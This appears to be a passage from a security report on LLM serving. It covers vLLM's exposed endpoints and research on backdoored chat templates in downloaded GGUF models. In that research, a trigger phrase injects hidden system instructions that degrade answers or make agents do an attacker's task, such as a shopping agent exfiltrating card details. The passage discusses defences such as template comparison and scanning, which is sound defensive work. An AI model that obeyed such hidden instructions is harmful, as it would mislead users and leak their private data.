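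These options are harmless on a server that only its owner can reach. For a public server, vLLM's *Security* recommends a reverse proxy, a separate server that passes on only approved kinds of request. The proxy is necessary because vLLM's API key protects only some of the server's addresses, and callers can use some of the unprotected ones to run the model or update its weights. The guide also warns operators not to let untrusted callers load adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that can change how the model behaves.

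The guide doesn't discuss prefill, forced calls or schemas as risks. Maintainers could add an operator setting for each, like the one for templates, so that a host could switch off whatever its customers don't need. XGrammar has a narrower role, because it enforces whatever grammar the server passes to it and has no information about who sent the request. Its maintainers could support the unblockable refusal token that Zhang and colleagues proposed, but the server is the better place to screen a schema's text.

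### Tampered templates in downloaded models

A business that builds an agent on open weights can write the request options into its own code, so that a user's text enters only the user message. It also has to check the files it downloads, because someone else may have changed the chat template.

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied this danger in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*. Many people download models as GGUF files, which contain both the weights and the template. A third party can replace the template with one that adds a hidden system instruction whenever the user's message contains a chosen phrase. The attacker does not change the weights or contact the business, and the model works normally until someone uses the phrase.

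Across 18 models, the phrase cut average accuracy on factual questions from about 90% to 15%. The wrong answers were fluent and plausible. The attack worked about equally well with four serving programs, because each runs the template that comes with the file. On AgentDojo, hidden instructions made the agent carry out the attacker's task in 60.9% of cases with Mistral-8B and 68.9% with GPT-OSS-20B. The rate was 19.2% with Qwen3-8B, which often focused on the user's task or reached its length limit while reasoning. In a demonstration with an invented customer, a shopping agent sent the customer's card details to the researchers in all four trials and then completed the purchase as usual.

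Ordinary defences against prompt injection did little to stop the attack, because the hidden instruction arrives in the system message rather than in a web page or tool result. One defence reduced the attack's success rate on another benchmark from 83.0% to 36.2%, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks.

The best protection is to compare the template in the downloaded file with the one the original developer published. Fogel and colleagues released a tool for this but consider the check impractical on a large scale, because many organisations customise their templates and every customised one would raise an alarm. That objection is weaker for a single business, which can compare the file with its own approved copy.

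Distribution platforms could do more to screen templates. Hugging Face's automated scans did not flag the researchers' tampered files. In April 2026, the site held more than 1.8 million GGUF files but only 3,130 distinct templates, so it could review each template once and examine new ones as they arrive. The researchers reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes software for running models locally, but neither had committed to a fix when the paper appeared. *BadTemplate* (2026), which describes a similar attack, proposes having a language model inspect templates for malicious instructions. This could help reviewers, although a careful attacker may be able to disguise the change.

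An honest business can also use the template to protect itself. When Fogel and colleagues put safety instructions in both the template and the system prompt, models refused 12.5% more malicious requests on average and refused no harmless ones. A user who controls the weights can delete those instructions.

### How long a restriction on closed models helps

If a closed model's API restricts prefill, people can't prefill a model that capable until an open-weight model matches it. Raschka measured this delay by finding, for each open-weight model, the first publicly available closed model that had scored as high on an index of several benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the delay was 93 days for the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 177 days for Amazon Ergo.

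Kimi K3.1 Pro scored about the same as Claude Fable 5.1, which rejects both prefill and forced calls. Kimi's weights came out 64 days after Fable 5.1. Since then, anyone with enough hardware has been able to use prefill on Kimi.

Models with equal scores on a general index may still differ in their ability at a particular harmful task. Other measurements also put open-weight models further behind the frontier. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, so an index that relies on public tests may make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are.

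Some harmful tasks don't require a frontier model. A report from October 2026, listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, describes how GLM 5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users had received the updates. Restricting prefill on a newer closed model gives little protection against tasks that open-weight models can already do, because an attacker can use an open-weight model instead.
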